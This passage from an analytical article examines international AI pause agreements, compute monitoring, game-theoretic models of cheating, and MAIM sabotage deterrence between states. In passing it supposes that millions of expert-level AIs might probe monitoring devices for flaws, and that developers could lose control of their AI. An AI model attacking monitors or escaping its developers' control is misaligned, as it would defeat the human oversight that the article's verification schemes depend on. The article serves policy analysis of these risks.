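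The remaining 1.5 percent of chips would still be useful to a cheat. For every million chips in a country, that is 15,000. If they were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in a little over six months. According to the plan, such a project would fall too far behind the open ones to matter for many years. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modelling behind this prediction a best guess and acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

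Besides finding the chips, inspectors enforcing the first pause would have to confirm that data centres were using them only to run existing models, not to train new ones. That requires monitoring devices, kits to convert existing data centres, and audit tools that do not expose private data. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer has recommended grants to organisations building this technology, estimates that it could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars and that the price of each new data centre would rise by 0.1 to 1 percent. If those figures are right, cost is a smaller obstacle than security. The devices would have to withstand tampering by a government that controls the building, and perhaps attacks by millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws in them.

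### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan asks whether two countries would keep to a pause even if the monitoring worked. The answer depends on the follower's catch-up time.

Let G be the gap in capability and a the amount the follower gains each month from its own research. The follower also learns from the leader, which closes a share d of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops advancing, the gap shrinks by a + dG per month. The follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/d months, where u = dG/a is the ratio, when the leader stops, of the follower's monthly gain from the leader to its monthly gain from its own research.

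If the follower was keeping pace until then, the raw lead was G/(a + dG) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u. In Gan's main scenario, the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, so the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. The follower gets 3.9/4.9, or 80 percent, of its initial progress from the leader. It closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest.

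The 80 percent figure is calculated from the two chosen numbers, not measured. With the same catch-up time, a raw lead of four months would give 94 percent, and a lead of eight months would give 58 percent.

### When cheating does not pay

In Gan's model, two countries each choose either to pause or to advance in secret. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the future is worth 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

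| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival answers too late | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each receive a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting only 0.6.

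Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a breakout in progress, and w the response window in months. A state that cheats escapes detection within the window with probability e^(−mw). It gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it doesn't, so the expected value of cheating is 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw). Keeping the deal is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better if the chance of escape is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Monitoring therefore needs only a 32 percent chance of detecting a breakout within the window, which requires mw to be at least 0.383.

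Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months for this level of monitoring to deter cheating. With a shorter window, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the countries would rather race than pay for the extra monitoring.

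A 32 percent chance of being caught deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a nervous government might want a higher chance of detection. For a 90 percent chance of catching a breakout within a 12-month window, m would have to be 0.192, six times the minimum. Monitoring at that level would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the deal.

### Why the deal runs out of time

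Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and that their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every year. Neither country uses the new chips to improve its models, and the visible gap stays the same. But a secret programme that starts two years into the pause has 16 times the computing power and does research four times as fast.

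| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the deal after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the deal stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. A fixed inspection standard would also become outdated. A system that needs ten months to detect a breakout would be quick enough at the start, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before the system detected the breakout.

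If monitoring costs half as much, the window has to be only 3.45 months and the deal holds through month 31.8. After that, too little time remains for a breakout to overtake the leader before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36. The model stops applying at that point, so the result does not mean that deterrence fails in month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the deal cannot start.

Slow governments also shorten the deal. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, the deal at the original cost lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to each of them.

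Plan A proposes a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these results. Gan's model includes nothing equivalent to compute destruction, which could make up the difference if cheaters expected to lose their chips. Freezing the number of chips, as Forethought suggests, would stop the window from shrinking.

### Closer rivals and unequal odds

In this model, a deal between closer rivals is harder to keep because the follower needs less time to overtake the leader. Throughout the table, the raw lead is six months and the monitoring cost is 27.

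| Case | Catch-up time at the start | Deal holds until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| Follower's own research at 27 percent of the leader's speed | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| Follower's own research at 42 percent of the leader's speed | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| Follower with equal computing power that learns nothing from the leader | 4.4 months | Never starts |

The follower in the main example does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. According to an estimate by 80,000 Hours, China has about a sixteenth of American computing power, or 6 percent. In Gan's model, that would give China a quarter of the American research speed, close to the second row of the table. If the model's other assumptions held for China, a deal would last about eight months instead of nearly 19.

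When two countries have equal capability and computing power, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so a deal can work only if a small lead is harmless. If a breakout becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the deal holds until month 12.4. If it becomes decisive after six, the deal never starts. Cheaper monitoring matters most in these cases. Halving its cost leaves enough time for a deal to begin even with the follower in the last row, which has equal computing power.

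In the cases so far, a wider gap helps the deal, but a higher chance of the leader winning a race hurts it. In the main example, each side expects half of the control if they race. If the leader expects 60 percent and the follower 40, the deal holds only until month 2.9. The follower then gets a smaller share of the benefits from cooperation, while the prize for a successful breakout is as large as before, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. The window it requires rises from 6.89 to 11.15 months. If the follower instead expects 55 percent, the deal lasts until month 25.7.

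In practice, a country that is further ahead would usually be more likely to win. Gan's model does not link the size of the lead to the chance of winning, so it can't show how large a gap would be best for a deal. In Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing, a middle-sized gap was best, and the two opposing effects here could produce a similar result.

These results are a problem for Plan A, which is meant to let other countries catch up. Its open research would help the follower learn faster, while Gan finds that halving the rate of learning would add 2.9 months to the catch-up time. China would also end up with a much larger share of the world's computing power. Plan A therefore gives up most of the time that a lead provides and relies on inspection and compute destruction instead. Near-equality might still make the deal seem fairer to China, but the inspectors would have to work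 faster.

### What the model leaves out

Gan's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its dates are illustrative. No evidence determines how much a government values survival or control, or what a unit of monitoring costs. Gan chose those numbers, and changing them shifts the dates considerably. The model's more general result, that growing computing power shortens the time to respond, depends much less on those choices.

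The main example also uses lower chances of catastrophe than Gan's own simulation of AI development, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather wait than restart after a breakout, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The deal could then work only between month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less deadly, and month 10.4.

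In the model, being overtaken is also a serious loss in itself. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start and meets no response for the full 36 months overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout is worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack.

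Even when a deal is possible, both countries may race because each expects the other to. In the model, every alarm is true and both sides see it, whereas real inspectors would raise false alarms and governments would dispute genuine ones. The model also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. If more thorough monitoring revealed more secrets, the deal would end sooner.

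## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) described a check that, unlike Plan A, does not need two governments to sign an agreement. A state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI threatens to disable the rival's project, so the rival holds back or lets inspectors in. The three called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It is an imposed check that a state behind in AI could use against one that is ahead.

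### The case for the threat

The argument starts from AI that does AI research without people, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. A state that began one a few months before its rivals might gain an overwhelming lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such a state might be able to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons, and that no rival would trust its promise not to. Even its allies would have reason to worry, because the developers might lose control of the AI.

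The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Under MAIM, however, a state must act before its rival's project succeeds, rather than retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

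Some critics doubt that AI will let one country dominate the others. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think the gap between countries may never become large enough, partly because a follower could steal the leader's model. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike might also survive one planned by AI. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effects on deterrence.

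The original proposal mixed a prediction with a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two and estimates how likely the prediction is to come true, with the United States as leader and China as follower:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months.
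- If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The chance of a six-month delay, using the same numbers, is 42 percent, because sabotage could slow American developers without making their government give up. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a threat can probably fail even when every step seems plausible.

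### Seeing a rival's progress

Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show how good its models are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that better algorithms may matter as much as chips and are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Analysts could also overestimate a rival's progress. Americans might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service.

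Suppose an intelligence agency watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. The agency has a 90 percent chance of flagging that one and a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average it will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

Inspectors in Iran could estimate breakout time from the country's uranium and centrifuges. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because the link between computing power and ability is poorly understood.

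Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to learn their secrets. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. But stealing a company's records is easier than understanding them. METR and Redwood had trouble analysing the Hugging Face attack even with OpenAI's cooperation, and spies would have to answer a harder question without such help. If the leader caught them, it would also struggle to tell whether they were there to monitor its progress or steal its methods.

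### Where the line is

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. Developers can also approach the line gradually, automating a little more of their research each month, so that no single step seems to justify a war. General improvements in programming ability bring AI closer to automating research, so a state cannot easily forbid progress toward automated research while allowing AI to get better at programming. Models can also gain abilities after training, when developers give them better tools.

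Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a destructive enough cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through talks, and a rival would learn from an early, minor act of sabotage that it had gone too far. But the comparison is imperfect because an attack on a power grid is plainly hostile, while companies do AI research every day for commercial reasons. A government might sincerely believe that its companies were far from the line.

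MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to observe and stop. But a line there would hold back advanced AI in general, including its benefits, and the leader would have more reason to resist it.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

The most advanced AI currently depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, and on chips from a fragile supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states can disrupt a rival's project. Critics reply that disruption may only delay the project, because developers can restore a saved version of a model, rebuild what they have lost, or move the work elsewhere. A government that expects attacks can also spread training across many sites or build protected ones. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often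 sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly.

The value of a delay depends on the lead. If the leader is six months ahead and loses six months while the follower keeps working, the lead disappears. If the leader retaliates and both lose six months, the gap does not change.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that gives in to the threat loses its project, which is roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. It may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. To deter it, the other side would have to threaten more than the project, and MIRI considers such threats much more likely to escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

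Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Protecting a project takes money and time away from research, and a state that accepts this loss while refusing to negotiate shows others more clearly what it intends. They want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

Keeping projects vulnerable has drawbacks. According to Delaney, a government that favoured MAIM could put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more. But if China can spy on a company, Russia or North Korea may be able to as well.

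### The risk of retaliation

The leader can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the RAND critics, argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

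The table uses invented numbers to show how likely domination by the leader must be before sabotage is better for a follower than waiting. The follower values the present balance of power at 100, domination by the leader at 0 and a major war at −100. Sabotage may start a war. If it doesn't, it may restore the balance, or it may fail and leave the follower's position unchanged.

| Chance that sabotage works if there is no war | 20% chance of war | 40% chance of war |
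|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | Never better |
| 80% | 48% | 91% |

For instance, if domination is 80 percent likely, waiting is worth 20. With a 20 percent chance of war and a 50 percent chance of success, sabotage is worth 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 28, so the follower acts. But an alarm that is right only one time in three would not justify sabotage in any of these cases. A careful follower would wait for better evidence, which might come too late.

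The leader can further weaken the threat by promising severe retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as an alternative American strategy. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without well-coordinated red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose an escalation ladder to reduce the danger. A state would start with limited disruption, which is less likely to cause a war, and escalate only if its rival continued. The rival would have several chances to back down, but only if the lead grew slowly enough.

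### How the size and speed of a lead matter

In a hypothetical case, a follower needs two months to detect a recursion, one month to issue warnings and two months to carry out limited sabotage. If the recursion takes 12 months to produce superintelligence, the follower still has seven months to negotiate or escalate. If it takes three months, the follower has time to issue warnings but not to carry out limited sabotage. If it takes one month, the recursion ends before the follower detects it. A follower that expects a fast recursion can therefore act only before it starts, when the evidence is weakest.

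Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have recursion taking months to years. MIRI reports that others think it could plausibly be much faster. AI Frontiers warns that uncertainty about the speed could be enough to start a war, because each side might strike first for fear that the other was about to.

When the leader pulls ahead slowly, the follower has more time to act but less reason to use force. Delaney points out that if progress is slow enough, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful when a recursion is fast enough to be dangerous but slow enough for a rival to respond.

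A larger lead makes sabotage more tempting, because the follower has less hope of catching up. China might still expect to close the gap or steal a model, but Russia is much further back. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. A small lead is reassuring only while research continues at its usual pace, because a recursion, in which AI systems do the AI research, could widen it quickly.

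### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also expect a race to provoke attacks, but conclude that governments should agree not to race. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded.

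Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and find none convincing. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Even a winner might lose control of its AI, or the few people who controlled it might become too powerful for courts and elections to restrain.

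They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back has an expected value of 10q, and racing has an expected value of 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so even rough verification could be enough.

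But this depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it is 9 instead of 2, a state needs to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it is 11, the state will race even when it is certain that the rival will hold back. President Trump's remarks in September 2026 about staying far ahead of China fit that last case better than a trust dilemma.

Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI, partly because the project would need the largest data centres. They accept that this could change if developers learned to train a superintelligence with less computing power or across many sites. If ordinary improvements in programming lead to automated research, as MIRI suggests, inspectors would also have to examine commercial projects.

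### Threats with and without an agreement

Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need military enforcement, because leaders who understood the danger would have little reason to break it. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would not accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations. They present the threat of sabotage as a step towards an agreement. States would begin with their own spying and sabotage, use the threat to obtain inspections, and later rely more on verification. In their 2025 reply, they describe MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years until states can build a more stable system.

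MIRI finds it circular to rely on threats of sabotage to get inspections, because a state needs those inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. The state could threaten other targets instead, such as harmless data centres, but that would be closer to blackmail. Threats can produce inspections, as when Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, but Iraq faced a far stronger country, which invaded anyway. A state that is behind in AI would be making demands of one at least as strong as itself.

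An agreement would make the threat of sabotage more workable by providing declared sites, agreed limits and inspectors who could report a breach. In Plan A, both governments accept in advance that each can destroy the other's new data centres. The threat is therefore more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. It would still have to be credible. Delaney thinks verification is crucial to whether any such arrangement lasts.

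*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for advanced AI by making its AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. This requires neither China's consent nor a threat to its data centres. But if superintelligence is as decisive as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, resilience might not protect the country that comes second.
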